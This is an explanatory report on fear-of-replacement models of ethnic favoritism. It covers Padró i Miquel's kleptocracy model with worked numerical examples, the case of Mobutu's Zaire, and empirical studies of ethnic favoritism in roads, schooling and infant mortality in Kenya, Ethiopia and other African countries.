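# Fear-of-replacement models of ethnic favoritism and exclusion

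## What the models set out to explain

In fear-of-replacement models, an ethnic group may back a ruler who makes its members poorer because it expects to do worse under whoever comes next. The models come from political economy, which applies the tools of economics to the conduct of governments, and they concern countries where politics is divided along ethnic lines. In this literature, an ethnic group is a set of people who class themselves together, and whom others class together, by traits passed down through descent, such as language or region of origin. The ruler's coethnics are the members of the ruler's group. The rival group is the one whose leader would probably take power if the ruler fell.

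In this report, rents are public funds that a ruler takes for himself. Patronage means jobs, contracts, posts or local projects that a ruler hands out in return for political support. Ethnic favoritism is public policy that treats the ruler's group better than another ruler would treat it. Because this definition compares one ruler with another, a favored group can still be poorer than it would be under an honest government.

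### Zaire under Mobutu

The standard example is the rule of Mobutu Sese Seko in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Mobutu, an army chief of staff, seized power in November 1965. Laurent Kabila's rebel army forced him out on May 17, 1997, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Onetime Kingdom Now a Ghost Town of Excesses Past*. Over that period, output per person fell by two-thirds in 2010 US dollars, from about $1,278 in 1965 to $425 in 1997, after peaking at $1,415 in 1974, according to the World Bank data in FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for the Democratic Republic of the Congo*. Nearly half of the loss came after 1990. American RadioWorks' *The top 10 corrupt politicians* reproduces an estimate by Transparency International, an anti-corruption organization, that Mobutu allegedly embezzled $5 billion.

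Mobutu's home region, Equateur, shared in the decline even though people from there ran the state. The CIA's *The Regions of Zaire* (1983), a handbook kept secret until 2011, reported that all but one of Mobutu's inner circle came from Equateur, yet the region had "benefited little". Fewer than half of its children attended school, and some teachers had gone four years without pay. Much of the government's spending there went to Gbadolite, Mobutu's home village, which got an international airport, a luxury hotel and a marble cathedral. The Los Angeles Times found that he was still a hero in the village years after his fall. IRIN's *Zaire* (1997), a United Nations briefing, described the rest of Equateur as having fallen back on subsistence farming.

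The case is good evidence that a ruler can neglect most of his home region and survive, but weaker evidence that the neglected people supported him. The CIA judged Equateur's peasants to be at least as dissatisfied as other Zairians, and attributed their quiet to apathy and to mistrust among the region's ethnic groups. For evidence of active support, the economist Padró i Miquel, whose model is the best known of the family, points to ethnic voting across Africa in *The Control of Politicians in Divided Societies* (2006). He also cites Mathieu Kérékou of Benin, an authoritarian ruler whom voters returned to office after multiparty elections began.

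A second puzzle is why such regimes governed so wastefully. In 1993 the economist Mancur Olson argued that a tyrant with a secure hold on power, a "stationary bandit", has reason to run the economy well because he takes a share of whatever it produces. In a set of lecture slides, *Oligarchies, Dictatorships and Political Transitions*, Ponzetto (2010) contrasts that argument with the record of long-lived African and Caribbean dictatorships, where growth was close to zero and most people stayed extremely poor. An adequate explanation has to account for both the waste and the regimes' survival.

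### Repression and favors

The simplest explanation is force, and Mobutu's regime used plenty of it. In 1978 the army attacked suspected insurgents in the Bandundu region and killed at least 350 people in the town of Idiofa. The CIA thought that fear of the security services and informers limited most opposition there to grumbling.

However, force requires people willing to apply it, and an explanation based on repression alone must also account for why soldiers and officials obey a ruler who robs their relatives. Mobutu's army was also weak. When about 2,000 exiled guerrillas invaded the mining region of Shaba in 1977, roughly 1,500 Moroccan troops had to help the army, and French legionnaires did much of the fighting when the guerrillas returned a year later. Foreign backing plainly helped Mobutu last, and no theory of ethnic support accounts for it. Repression also does little to explain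 why people vote for a bad ruler, or take up arms for one, when they could stay at home.

Padró i Miquel leaves repression out of the model to find out whether support for a ruler could survive without force. In the model, a ruler who loses his group's support falls at once, and the group suffers no bloodshed. This does not show that force was unimportant in any actual country.

The other familiar explanation is that the ruler buys loyalty with favors. This explains the loyalty of those at the top of the ruler's group well. In Zaire, Mobutu's fellow Ngbandi held many of the ministries, army commands and state companies, so they had good reason to defend him. It explains the loyalty of ordinary members less well. Padró i Miquel quotes the Kenyan writer Koigi wa Wamwere, who described the ruling elite as getting the cream of government service, lesser elites the crumbs and the ordinary members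 of the group "dust". If those ordinary members pay more in taxes than they receive in patronage, favors don't explain their loyalty.

Favors also don't explain why competition within the group fails to limit how much the ruler steals. If a ruler keeps billions for himself, another ambitious member of his group could offer the same patronage and steal less. If the group could freely accept the better offer, challengers would undercut one another until whoever won could steal little. Something must make it dangerous for the group to replace its leader, even with another of its own members.

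### Fear of the successor

Fear-of-replacement models take their name from their explanation of why people support a ruler from their own group who steals from them. These supporters don't realistically expect an honest government to replace him. If he fell, his successor might come from the rival group, and that ruler would steal too and give the jobs and roads to other people. Supporters therefore tolerate the present ruler's theft as long as their fear of such a successor outweighs their losses. The ruler knows this and can steal up to that limit.

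Supporting a challenger from inside the group does not solve the problem, because the incumbent must be removed first, and that gives the rival group a chance to take power. Padró i Miquel argues that the ruler's supporters would not believe a rival group's leader who promised to treat them fairly, since nothing would hold that leader to the promise once in office.

Liberia under Samuel Doe, who ruled in the 1980s, is an extreme example of this logic. According to George Ayittey, whom Padró i Miquel cites, ordinary members of Doe's ethnic group, the Krahn, received none of the spoils of government. They still helped defend the regime. It was almost exclusively Krahn and had committed atrocities against other groups, so they expected retribution against all Krahn if it lost.

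Zaire is a more mixed case because only some of the fear that helped Mobutu was ethnic. The CIA found that many people tolerated him because they credited him with preventing a return to the chaos of the early 1960s, when two provinces seceded and rebellions spread through several others. People in every region shared that fear, and it had no particular ethnic content. The handbook also describes an ethnic fear. When former members of parliament founded an illegal opposition party in 1982, suspicion that it was a front for leaders of the Luba, one of the country's larger groups, reduced its appeal to Zairians who were otherwise tired of Mobutu. The models isolate this ethnic fear, which in real cases can be hard to separate from the ordinary dread of civil war.

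### The conditions the argument needs

The argument applies to a country with a bad ruler only if three assumptions hold. Padró i Miquel states them, and Ponzetto labels them ethnic division, weak institutions and bureaucratic incapacity.

**Politics organized by group.** The ruler needs the backing of his own ethnic group and can't count on any other. This requires that people find it very hard to change their group, and that the ruler depend on the same base of support in the future as he does now. Otherwise, he could replace his supporters with others who would accept less, and those he dropped could escape exclusion by passing as members of whichever group was in power.

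**Succession without settled rules.** Removing the ruler must raise the chance that power passes to the rival group. *Personal Rule* (Jackson and Rosberg 1984) gives the classic description of regimes without settled rules of succession. Under personal rule, constitutions and regulations exist on paper, but officials act on the understanding that everyone evades them. Friendship, kinship, factional alliance and ethnic fellowship count instead. A person's power depends more on the resources at his disposal than on the office he holds, so when the ruler falls, the standing of everyone connected with him is in doubt.

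The usual examples are two successions. After Jomo Kenyatta died in 1978, Daniel arap Moi became president of Kenya, and posts throughout the state moved from Kenyatta's Kikuyu to Moi's Kalenjin. In Cameroon, the handover from Ahmadou Ahidjo to Paul Biya in 1982 led to an ethnic purge of the bureaucracy. Both cases show how much a group can lose when the ruler changes. But neither began with a group overthrowing its own leader, so they are weaker evidence that disloyalty makes such a loss more likely, which is what the argument strictly requires. Kelsall (2013), in *Africa and the succession trap*, still expected disputed successions to threaten growth in many African countries.

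**The state can tax activities more easily than people.** An income tax requires records and competent officials. Many African governments after independence had neither, and instead raised money through marketing boards, state bodies that were the only legal buyers of a crop and could pay farmers less than it was worth. A levy on coffee affects coffee growers of every ethnic group. If the ruler taxes the rival group's crop too heavily, its farmers will switch to another, though a farmer with mature coffee trees loses a lot by planting rice. The cost of switching therefore limits how much more the ruler can take from the rival group than from his own. He can favor his own group more freely when spending, because ministers can reserve government posts for people from its region. As a result, the ruler taxes everyone and returns part of the money to his own supporters as patronage.

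Fear of the successor depends on the first two of these assumptions. The assumption about taxation explains the waste. A ruler who hands back some patronage can then raise taxes on both groups, and he gains from doing so even when the jobs and projects are worth less to his supporters than they cost the country.

### Discounting, value and equilibrium

To make these comparisons, the models use discounting, which means counting a future gain or loss for less than a present one. With a discount factor of 0.9, a loss of $100 next year counts as $90 today, and the same loss in two years counts as $81. The value of living under a given ruler is the discounted total of all the gains and losses a person expects from now on, including those that would follow a change of ruler.

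The country can be compared to an apartment building with two wings. The manager lives in the east wing and keeps his job as long as the east-wing residents support him. He overcharges each east-wing household by $100 a year, net of the repairs he does there. A manager from the west wing would cost the same household $300 a year, because the repairs would go to the west wing. If the east wing dismisses its manager, nobody is overcharged for a year. Then a permanent manager takes over, who is equally likely to come from either wing.

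At a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the manager costs an east-wing household $1,000 in present terms. Dismissing him costs $1,800, because of the even chance of paying $300 a year forever, so the household keeps him. A household that cared much less about the future, with a discount factor below 0.5, would dismiss him because the free year would be worth the risk.

A manager who understands this will go above $100. In equilibrium, everyone does the best they can given what they expect of the others, and those expectations are correct. In the building, this means that residents correctly predict what the next east-wing manager would charge, and each east-wing manager charges as much as residents will tolerate. If the west-wing figure stays at $300, the overcharge in the east wing settles at about $245. All of it comes from uncertainty about the succession. If the building's rules guaranteed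 that the next manager would also be from the east wing, the overcharge would settle at zero, since residents could dismiss one manager after another at no risk.

### Where the idea came from

Following Robert Barro (1973) and John Ferejohn (1986), economists modeled politicians as agents of voters, who keep them in line by replacing them when results are bad. Ferejohn noted that divisions among citizens could weaken this control, as people compete for a place in the ruler's coalition. The fear-of-replacement models keep the threat of dismissal but assume that carrying it out is dangerous.

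The answers draw on three earlier bodies of work about Africa and other post-colonial societies, all of which Padró i Miquel acknowledges. Robert Bates showed in 1981 how African governments taxed farmers through marketing boards while subsidizing some of the same people, and he later described ethnicity as a way to decide whom to exclude from the benefits. Donald Horowitz observed in 1985 that ethnic groups often specialize in different kinds of work, which makes a tax on an activity partly a tax on a group. Jackson and Rosberg supplied the account of succession.

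Jackson and Rosberg describe personal rule as a contest within a small political class, with ordinary people mostly unorganized and too weak to affect it. In the models, by contrast, a whole ethnic group weighs its prospects and decides whether the ruler stays. Padró i Miquel assumes that the group can act together, reasoning that any difficulty in doing so would only let the ruler steal more. That is a fair defense of the conclusion about theft, but it leaves open whether the fears of ordinary supporters keep such rulers in office, or only the fears of the few thousand people with posts to lose.

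Most of the evidence comes from Africa, largely from the decades after independence, but the reasoning is not specific to that setting. In *Reservations and the Politics of Fear*, Anderson and Francois apply it to villages in India, where the law reserves some political offices for members of disadvantaged groups. If people support bad leaders from their own group because they fear other groups, reserving an office should ease that fear. They find that reservations do improve village government, except where the group in question is extremely powerful or extremely weak. Padró i Miquel notes that even in countries with strong institutions, a conservative voter may tolerate a disappointing conservative candidate for fear of electing a liberal.

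The models treat membership of an ethnic group as fixed, which Padró i Miquel presents as a simplification. Historically, governments did much to shape the groups that matter in politics. British officials in Uganda steered Nilotic peoples into the army and the Baganda into the civil service. In the Congo, the Belgians recruited police from what they regarded as "martial races", which gave those groups an advantage over their neighbors. It is also not always obvious which group is a ruler's own. Other Zairians resented the "Equateurians" who governed them, but the CIA reported that people within Equateur saw Mobutu's group, the Ngbandi, as pampered foreigners. They preferred their local officials to come from outside the region rather than from a rival group inside it.

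## How a ruler can take from his own group and keep its support

In the apartment building example, the west-wing manager's charge of $300 a year was assumed. In a country, how badly a rival ruler would treat the group depends on what his own supporters would tolerate, which depends on how much they fear the group now in power. Padró i Miquel's model, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2007, therefore solves for both rulers' behavior at once. Following it requires only algebra and one derivative.

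### The players and the order of moves

The country has two ethnic groups, A and B, and two kinds of work, each suited to a different group. A person who does the work that suits his group earns ω each period. If he switches to the other kind, he earns θ less. Nobody can change groups.

The cost θ measures how closely a group's wealth is tied to one activity, and it can differ between the groups. It is high for farmers with mature trees and for traders who depend on kin networks, and close to zero where both groups do much the same work.

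A leader from one of the groups runs the state, and each group has an unlimited supply of identical people who could replace him. He sets a tax on each activity and an amount of patronage, such as jobs and projects, for each group. Patronage that costs η per member is worth R(η) to each member. The first patronage a group receives is worth more than it costs, but each addition is worth less than the one before. The leader keeps the revenue he doesn't spend, and he gets nothing once he is out of office.

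Each period runs in the same order:

1. The leader announces taxes and patronage.
2. His own group decides whether to support him.
3. Members of both groups choose their work.
4. If his group supports him, his policy takes effect. The group still holds power next period with probability p_keep. Otherwise, the rival group dislodges him despite his supporters.
5. If his group withdraws its support, he falls at once. The state collects no taxes and hands out no patronage for that period. The next period begins with a new leader, who comes from the same group with probability p_oust and from the rival group otherwise.

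Padró i Miquel assumes that a group is more likely to hold power next period if it supports its leader (p_keep) than if it removes him (p_oust). The larger the difference between these probabilities, the more the group's hold on the state depends on him.

He looks for a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which people's choices depend only on which group holds power and on what has already happened in the current period, so nobody rewards or punishes conduct from earlier periods. The model has exactly one such equilibrium.

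### When the group keeps its ruler

Let V_own be the value, in the discounted sense, of life for a group member when his own group holds power, and V_rival its value when the rival group does. A member of the ruler's group who supports him can expect

ω − τ_own + R(η) + δ[p_keep V_own + (1 − p_keep) V_rival]

where τ_own is the tax on the group's activity and δ is the discount factor. If the group removes the ruler, the member keeps his whole income this period but faces worse odds in the next:

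ω + δ[p_oust V_own + (1 − p_oust) V_rival]

The group supports the ruler as long as the first amount is at least as large as the second. Income cancels out, and the condition becomes

τ_own − R(η) ≤ δ(p_keep − p_oust)(V_own − V_rival)

The left side is net extraction, Φ, which is the taxes the ruler takes from each member of his own group minus the value of the patronage they receive. Ponzetto notes that Φ is also the group's loss compared with a period of anarchy. When Φ is positive, members support the ruler even though they would be richer in the current period with no government.

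The right side is what supporters lose by being disloyal. It is the product of the importance of the future, the group's loss of security and the harm a rival ruler would do. If any of these is zero, the ruler can take nothing from his supporters. With the apartment building's figures (p_keep = 1, p_oust = 0.5, δ = 0.9), the condition gives $245 a year, the amount at which the overcharge settled.

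A challenger from the same group can't win by offering to steal less, because once in office he would face the same condition as the ruler he replaced and would take the same Φ. Group members expect this, so V_own already accounts for theft by all their future leaders.

### The ruler's best policy

A ruler who breaks the support condition loses everything, so he always meets it. He then takes as much as it allows.

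The ruler gives the rival group no patronage because its members can't keep him in office. He taxes his own group up to the point of revolt, so the tax on that group, τ_own, equals Φ + R(η), with Φ at its maximum.

Tax on the rival group has a different limit. A rival farmer who stays in his usual work pays τ_rival, while one who switches pays τ_own and loses θ. He stays as long as τ_rival is no more than τ_own + θ. The ruler goes right up to that point:

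τ_rival = τ_own + θ = Φ + R(η) + θ

The two taxes therefore rise together. To collect more from the rival group, the ruler must also tax his own group more, and to do that safely he must compensate his supporters with patronage. This makes patronage profitable for him even when it is wasteful. Suppose his group makes up a share π of the population. Patronage worth one extra dollar to each supporter lets him raise everyone's tax by a dollar, but he pays for the patronage of only a share π of the people. His take per inhabitant is

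Φ + R(η) − πη + (1 − π)θ

and it is largest where R′(η) = π, which means that the last dollar of patronage is worth only π dollars to the person who gets it. A government that cared about everyone's welfare would stop at R′(η) = 1, where the last dollar spent is worth a dollar. A ruler whose group is half the population keeps spending until the last dollar is worth 50 cents.

If the model is right, a ruler should tax the rival group most heavily on wealth that its owners can't move. Padró i Miquel cites Ghana, where every government taxed cocoa farmers heavily except that of Kofi Busia, who came from the Ashanti region, where many of the farmers lived. In Kenya, where the Kikuyu controlled the coffee-growing areas, discrimination against coffee was much less evident. These few cases fit the model, but Kimuli Kasara's comparison of crop taxes across Africa, discussed below, found that rulers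 taxed their own group's farmers more heavily.

### A worked example

The difference between V_own and V_rival in the support condition is still unknown. It is easiest to find when the two groups are alike in size, switching cost and succession odds.

Under a ruler from his own group, a person nets ω − Φ each period. Under a rival ruler he nets ω − Φ − R − θ, because he pays θ more in tax and gets no patronage. The difference is θ + R per period. It tends to last, because a group that holds power now is likelier to hold it next period than a group that doesn't. The first group's chance is p_keep and the second's is 1 − p_keep, so holding power now adds 2p_keep − 1 to the chance of holding it next time. Therefore

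V_own − V_rival = (θ + R) + δ(2p_keep − 1)(V_own − V_rival)

Solving for the difference and putting it into the support condition gives

Φ = Ψ(θ + R), where Ψ = δ(p_keep − p_oust) / (1 − δ(2p_keep − 1))

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Income is 10, θ is 1, and the two groups are equal in size. Patronage is worth the square root of its cost, so R = √η. The other values are δ = 0.9, p_keep = 0.9 and p_oust = 0.5.

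The ruler spends 1 on patronage for each member of his group, although the efficient amount is 0.25. The extra 0.75 is worth only 0.5 to the person who receives it. The ruler still gains, because the extra patronage costs him 0.375 per inhabitant and lets him raise every inhabitant's tax by 0.5.

Ψ is 0.36 divided by 0.28, or about 1.29, so Φ is 2.57. Members of the ruler's group pay 3.57 in tax, get patronage worth 1, and end up with 7.43. Members of the rival group pay 4.57, get nothing, and end up with 5.43. The ruler keeps 3.57 per inhabitant, more than a third of the country's income.

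The ruler's supporters could get 10 this year by removing him, but their chance of holding power next year would fall from 90 to 50 percent. Holding power is worth 7.14 to each of them in discounted terms, so their expected loss is 0.9 × 0.4 × 7.14, or 2.57, which equals the extra they would get this year. If he took any more, they would remove him.

A government that provided the efficient amount of patronage to both groups and stole nothing would leave everyone with 10.25. The favored group has therefore lost more than a quarter of what it could have had. Its members are still better off than the other group by 2, and that advantage makes them afraid to act.

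The result depends heavily on succession. If p_oust is 0.8 instead of 0.5, Φ drops to 0.64 and the ruler's group nets 9.36. This is because the group can now dismiss its leader with little risk of losing power. The ruler is just as greedy, and a rival ruler would still treat the group worse than its own ruler does.

### How fear spreads from one group to the other

When the groups differ, how much a ruler from one group can take depends on how much a ruler from the other can take. Group A fears a leader from group B more if that leader can tax A heavily. He can do that only if he can also tax B heavily, because the two taxes rise and fall together. And he can tax B heavily only if B fears a leader from A.

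Suppose that only the rival group's switching cost rises, from 1 to 3, because its farmers have planted trees. Nothing has changed for the ruler's own group, A, which can switch as easily as before. The change still costs its members money:

1. A ruler from A can now tax B more heavily, since its farmers are less able to escape.
2. Members of B therefore have more to fear from rule by A, and will tolerate more theft from a leader of their own.
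3. If a B leader came to power, he could raise taxes on B, and so on A as well.
4. Members of A foresee this and tolerate more theft from their present ruler.

Extraction from the ruler's own group rises from 2.57 to 3.50. A ruler from B would take 4.22 from each member of B. Padró i Miquel calls this the amplification of kleptocracy. A weakness in one group's position makes rulers from either group less accountable.

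Reform in one group affects the other in the same way. If p_oust rises to 0.8 in the rival group alone, extraction from the ruler's own group falls from 2.57 to 1.62, even though succession in the ruler's group is no safer than before. Extraction falls because everyone has less to fear from a rival leader whose supporters can safely dismiss him.

The table gives the results for these cases. In the last row, the switching cost is zero, so the ruler can no longer tax one group more than the other. Half of the extraction remains, because he can still reserve patronage for his own supporters.

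| Case | Taken from each member of the ruler's group (Φ) | Ruler's group nets | Rival group nets | Ruler keeps per inhabitant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2.57 | 7.43 | 5.43 | 3.57 |
| p_oust = 0.8 for both groups | 0.64 | 9.36 | 7.36 | 1.64 |
| p_oust = 0.8 for the rival group only | 1.62 | 8.38 | 6.38 | 2.62 |
| θ = 3 for the rival group only | 3.50 | 6.50 | 2.50 | 5.50 |
| θ = 0 for both groups | 1.29 | 8.71 | 7.71 | 1.79 |

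### What raises and lowers extraction

Extraction rises with p_keep and falls with p_oust, whichever group's odds change. A ruler therefore gains by making himself hard to remove and by leaving his group no safe way to replace him. Elections alone do not change this. Padró i Miquel warns that nominal democratization may leave the mechanism intact, and argues that reforms must limit unequal treatment of groups and make competition within them less dangerous.

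Some evidence from outside the model supports the role of p_oust. *Making Autocracy Work*, a study of unusually successful autocracies, focuses on the selectorate, the people whose backing keeps a leader in office. Successful autocracies changed leaders more often than unsuccessful ones. When leaders died of natural causes, the selectorate seemed able to name a successor without losing power. This is consistent with a high p_oust, though these selectorates need not be ethnic groups.

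A closer test comes from the Indian state of Maharashtra, which assigns reserved village offices by lottery. A reservation in effect sets both p_keep and p_oust to 1 at the next election for the group that receives it, so the gap between them disappears. Anderson and Francois (2020), in *Political Quotas and Governance*, an earlier version of their article, explain why very small and very large groups should gain nothing from this. Very small groups almost never win an open election, with or without their usual leader, and very large groups can win with any leader.

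Anderson and Francois surveyed 9,132 households in 320 villages in 2007. In open elections, sub-castes with less than a quarter of the village's population supplied the village head about 2 percent of the time. Those with between a quarter and a half did so about 30 percent of the time, and those with more than half, 65 percent. For the middle-sized groups, reservations brought more anti-poverty programs and stronger village finances. These gains were larger where leaders of other groups were likely to be less accountable, as we would expect if fear spreads between groups.

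This is good evidence for the central condition because reservations were assigned to villages at random, and the rival theories that Anderson and Francois examine don't predict gains only for groups in the middle. It is less direct evidence about theft, because village heads in Maharashtra can hardly tax anyone, so the version of the model tested there concerns leaders who neglect their work. Nobody can observe p_keep and p_oust, so Anderson and Francois also had to infer them from group size.

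**Patience.** Supporters who care more about the future are easier to exploit. Lowering δ from 0.9 to 0.5 in the worked example reduces Φ from 2.57 to 0.67, because supporters give less weight to the years they might spend under a rival ruler.

A ruler whose group is small wastes more on patronage. If his group is a quarter of the population, he spends 4 on each member for benefits worth 2, but if it is three-quarters, he spends 0.44 for benefits worth 0.67. With the other numbers unchanged, however, the majority's ruler takes more from each of his supporters than the minority's ruler does (3.24 compared with 2.76). The majority has more to fear from losing power, because a minority ruler would tax it to pay for lavish patronage to a few. In practice, so large a group could probably replace its leader and stay in power, which would reduce how much he takes. Padró i Miquel finds that the overall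 effect of group size on theft can be positive or negative.

**Durable projects.** Patronage in the main model lasts one period, like a salary. In an extension, Padró i Miquel lets the ruler build things that last, and finds that the ruler builds too few of them. People may lose a salary when the ruler falls, but they will still have a road, so the road gives them little reason to defend him. If a road never wears out, serves both groups equally and stays usable during an upheaval, the ruler builds 1 percent of the efficient amount, assuming a discount factor of 0.9 and benefits that grow with the square root of the amount built. He does better with projects that decay quickly or that a successor could deny to his supporters. Padró i Miquel offers this as a reason African governments spent heavily on wages and built little infrastructure. By the same reasoning, a road through the ruler's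 home region earns him little loyalty.

### Which assumptions drive the result

The model assumes exactly two groups, so losing power always means rule by the rival. With several groups, the successor might come from a friendly one, and supporters would weigh how each possible ruler would treat them. The mechanism still works as long as the average ruler from another group would treat them worse than their own leader does. The model excludes rulers whose own group is too small to keep them in office and who must offer other groups something in return for support. The models of cabinet sharing discussed below cover that case.

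The model assumes that each group acts as one. This assumption matters mainly for who benefits, since poor coordination would only help the ruler. In the model, every member also gets the same patronage. But if a few officials receive most of it and their support is enough to keep the ruler in office, he has no reason to compensate the rest, who might be better off without him.

**Certain removal.** The model makes the extreme assumption that a ruler falls as soon as his group deserts him, but Φ stays the same if desertion can fail and failed attempts have no consequences. If desertion succeeds only half the time, for example, an attempt brings half the expected gain and half the expected loss, so the balance between them doesn't change. If the ruler punishes failed attempts, this repression lets him take more than fear alone allows. When desertion succeeds with probability q and each member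 loses F after a failed attempt, the most he can take rises by F(1 − q)/q, even before fear spreads between the groups.

In Padró i Miquel's model, leaders can announce policy for the current period but can't bind themselves for later ones. If they could, a challenger would win his group's support by promising never to steal. Anderson and Francois let candidates make binding promises for one term, and likewise conclude that leaders could not exploit their position if those promises lasted forever.

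In this equilibrium, no one responds to conduct in earlier periods. Padró i Miquel shows that even if the group did, it couldn't restrain its ruler further on its own. The worst it can do is dismiss him, and that threat already limits his theft. A threat to dismiss him for stealing less than Φ isn't credible, because the group would lose more by dismissing him than it would save.

The two groups could do much better by acting together. Suppose each agrees to remove its own leader if he steals from either group, and both expect a return to the old equilibrium if either fails to. In the worked example, everyone gets 10.25 a year under this pact. A ruler trying to break it could offer his supporters at most 11 for one year, by giving them everything he took from the other group. After that, they would go back to getting 7.43 a year in power and 5.43 out of it. In discounted terms, each supporter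 would get about 71 by accepting the offer and about 102 by removing the ruler and keeping the pact.

On these numbers, both groups would do much better under the pact, so a lack of trust prevents it. Each group must believe that the other would remove a leader from its own ranks for robbing outsiders. Padró i Miquel thinks such trust is rare in divided societies, and that this is one reason rulers work to keep groups apart. But his main result assumes the distrust, and the model doesn't explain it. The result depends most on this assumption and on the conditions that changing leaders endangers the group's hold on power and that rulers can treat groups unequally.

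Obstacles to cooperation also protect the ruler in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2003). He has no loyal group, and two groups can remove him only by acting together. Because he can block any alliance by bribing one of them, neither group tries to remove him, and he never has to pay the bribe. Greater patience weakens this ruler because his subjects care more about the democracy that would replace him. In Padró i Miquel's model, greater patience strengthens the ruler as long as the groups don't cooperate.

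## Evidence that rulers favor their own group in roads, schools, health and night lights

Supporters have reason to fear a rival group's leader only if rulers treat their own groups better. Comparing the ruler's group with other groups can't show whether they do, because his group may have been better off before he took office. In Kenya, for example, the Kikuyu were already ahead in schooling at independence, and they would probably have stayed ahead for years whoever was president.

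Economists therefore compare how the same district or ethnic group fares in years when a coethnic rules and in years when someone else does. They then subtract the change in the rest of the country over the same years, so that a national boom or drought doesn't count as favoritism. This method, called difference-in-differences, measures ethnic favoritism as defined above.

The method can mislead if the group's fortunes were already changing for some other reason. A poor group may already be catching up with the rest of the country when one of its members takes power, or its growing wealth may have helped him take power. Researchers can test for this by pretending the ruler changed a few years earlier or later than he did. If the gain also appears at the false date, something other than favoritism is probably causing it.

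### Roads in Kenya and Ethiopia

The best-known study of this kind, *The Value of Democracy* (Burgess, Jedwab and colleagues, 2015), traces road building in Kenya from 1963 to 2011. Kenya's presidents in that time were Jomo Kenyatta, a Kikuyu, until 1978; Daniel arap Moi, a Kalenjin, until 2002; and then Mwai Kibaki, another Kikuyu. Colonial officials had drawn district borders along ethnic lines, so a single group made up the majority in 38 of the 41 districts. Roads were the largest item in the development budget, at about 15 percent, and the president's office closely controlled them.

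For each district and year, Burgess and colleagues divided the district's share of road spending by its share of the population. A score of 1 means the district got its proportional share. To check the government's figures, they also measured paved roads on Michelin maps, which the French tire company made for its own purposes.

Over the whole period, the president's coethnic districts received twice the road spending and almost five times the length of new paved road that would be expected from their population. Spending shifted quickly when the presidency changed hands. Kalenjin districts got about half of their proportional share before Kenyatta died and nearly three times their share under Moi. Groups that never held the presidency, about 70 percent of the population, got less than their share in every year of single-party rule.

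Burgess and colleagues tested whether the president's coethnic districts were simply the best places to build. They simulated a road network of the same total length that gave priority to links between large towns that were close together. In the simulation, those districts got no significant advantage.

Kenya also changed its political system twice. Kenyatta's government banned the main opposition party in 1969, and Moi allowed multiparty elections again in 1992, so each president governed under both systems. Under single-party rule, districts of the president's ethnic group received almost three times the average road spending and more than five times the average length of new paved road. In the multiparty years, the bias was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

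That does not show that the bias was gone. In the authors' preferred calculation, the best estimates for the multiparty years are still about 1.4 times average spending and 2.9 times average paved length, with wide margins of error. The decline after 1992 was gradual, and it coincided with pressure from aid donors and the growth of a freer press. With only two changes of system in one country, it is hard to tell which of these mattered most.

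Burgess and colleagues adapted Padró i Miquel's model to explain the result. In their version, everyone pays the same tax, and the law, parliament and press limit how far the ruler can discriminate when he spends. Spending per person on any group can't exceed k times the national average. If k is 1, he must spend the same amount per person on both groups.

As before, the ruler uses patronage to raise taxes without losing his group's support. Giving each supporter another dollar's worth now costs him 1/k dollars per inhabitant, because he must also spend something on the other group. It lets him raise everyone's tax by R′(η), the value of that last dollar to the person who gets it, so he keeps spending until R′(η) = 1/k. If his group is half the population and nothing restrains him, k is 2 and the last dollar is worth 50 cents, as in the original model.

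A tighter limit also reduces how much the ruler can steal. With equal taxes and the other numbers from the worked example, he takes 1.29 from each supporter when k is 2, 0.41 when k is 1.5, and nothing when k is 1. He can take less because supporters have less to fear from a rival ruler, whom the limit would also bind.

Burgess and colleagues estimate that k was 2.68 during Moi's single-party rule, 1.62 in his multiparty years and 1.00 under Kibaki. They attribute the decline to closer scrutiny of the president. After multiparty politics returned, the number of stories about roads in the *Daily Nation*, one of Kenya's main newspapers, roughly doubled from about 25 a year. They find no sign that presidents were instead using roads to win over large or ethnically mixed districts that might swing an election.

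Kenya's presidents favored their own districts more heavily in paved roads than in road spending as a whole. This fits poorly with another part of the theory. Padró i Miquel, a coauthor of the Kenyan study, had argued that rulers would neglect durable projects, since supporters keep a road even if the ruler who built it falls. Burgess and colleagues suggest that paved roads impress supporters because they are so visible. Another reason may be that roads bring construction jobs and need upkeep, both of which a successor can take away.

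In Ethiopia, Perra (2026), in *Road to division*, followed the road network from the late 1960s to 2016 across squares of land five kilometers wide. Squares where the local majority shared the ruling elite's ethnicity received 8.7 percent more road investment than comparable squares, and their road surfaces improved more. Perra also measured how new roads built between 1997 and 2016 affected light at night, a common sign of economic activity. Brightness rose by 0.27 standard deviations in the squares that benefited from the building program, and by 0.51 in coethnic areas. (A standard deviation measures how much brightness typically varies.)

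In Ethiopia, roads in the ruler's coethnic areas seem to have done more good than roads elsewhere. We might expect the opposite if rulers waste money on their own group, as the model predicts. But this is only weak evidence against the prediction, because coethnic areas may have received other favors at the same time.

### Schools and infant deaths

Few African governments have published decades of school or health spending by ethnic group. *Does the Leader's Ethnicity Matter?* (Franck and Rainer 2012) uses household surveys from 18 African countries instead. Most Africans who attend primary school do so between the ages of 6 and 13, so an adult's year of birth shows who was ruling during that person's school years. Women in the surveys also reported every child they had borne, including those who had died. The data cover more than a million births and the schooling of more than a million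 people.

People whose school years fell entirely under a coethnic leader were 2.25 percentage points more likely to attend primary school and 1.80 points more likely to finish it. Babies born under a coethnic leader were 0.37 points less likely to die in their first year, compared with an average death rate of 10 percent. These gains equal about three years of ordinary progress in these countries. A coethnic leader who came to power when people were already 14 to 21 had no significant effect on their primary schooling, as we would expect if the leader caused the gains.

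Individual countries differ widely from the averages. In the Central African Republic, Congo-Brazzaville, Ethiopia and Gabon, some of the effects on education exceeded 10 percentage points. Franck and Rainer found no favoritism in Guinea or Mali.

Congo-Brazzaville is the clearest case. Its first two presidents were Kongo, from the south. In 1968 Marien Ngouabi, a Mbochi from the north, took power in a coup, and Mbochi presidents ruled until 1992. Mbochi children had been well behind Kongo children in schooling but soon overtook them. Ngouabi's government hired many new teachers in Mbochi areas, and he and his Mbochi successors built schools in the north and gave Mbochi students most of the financial aid. The country's smaller groups had started at about the same level as the Mbochi but kept lagging behind the Kongo, which suggests that the Mbochi were not simply catching up.

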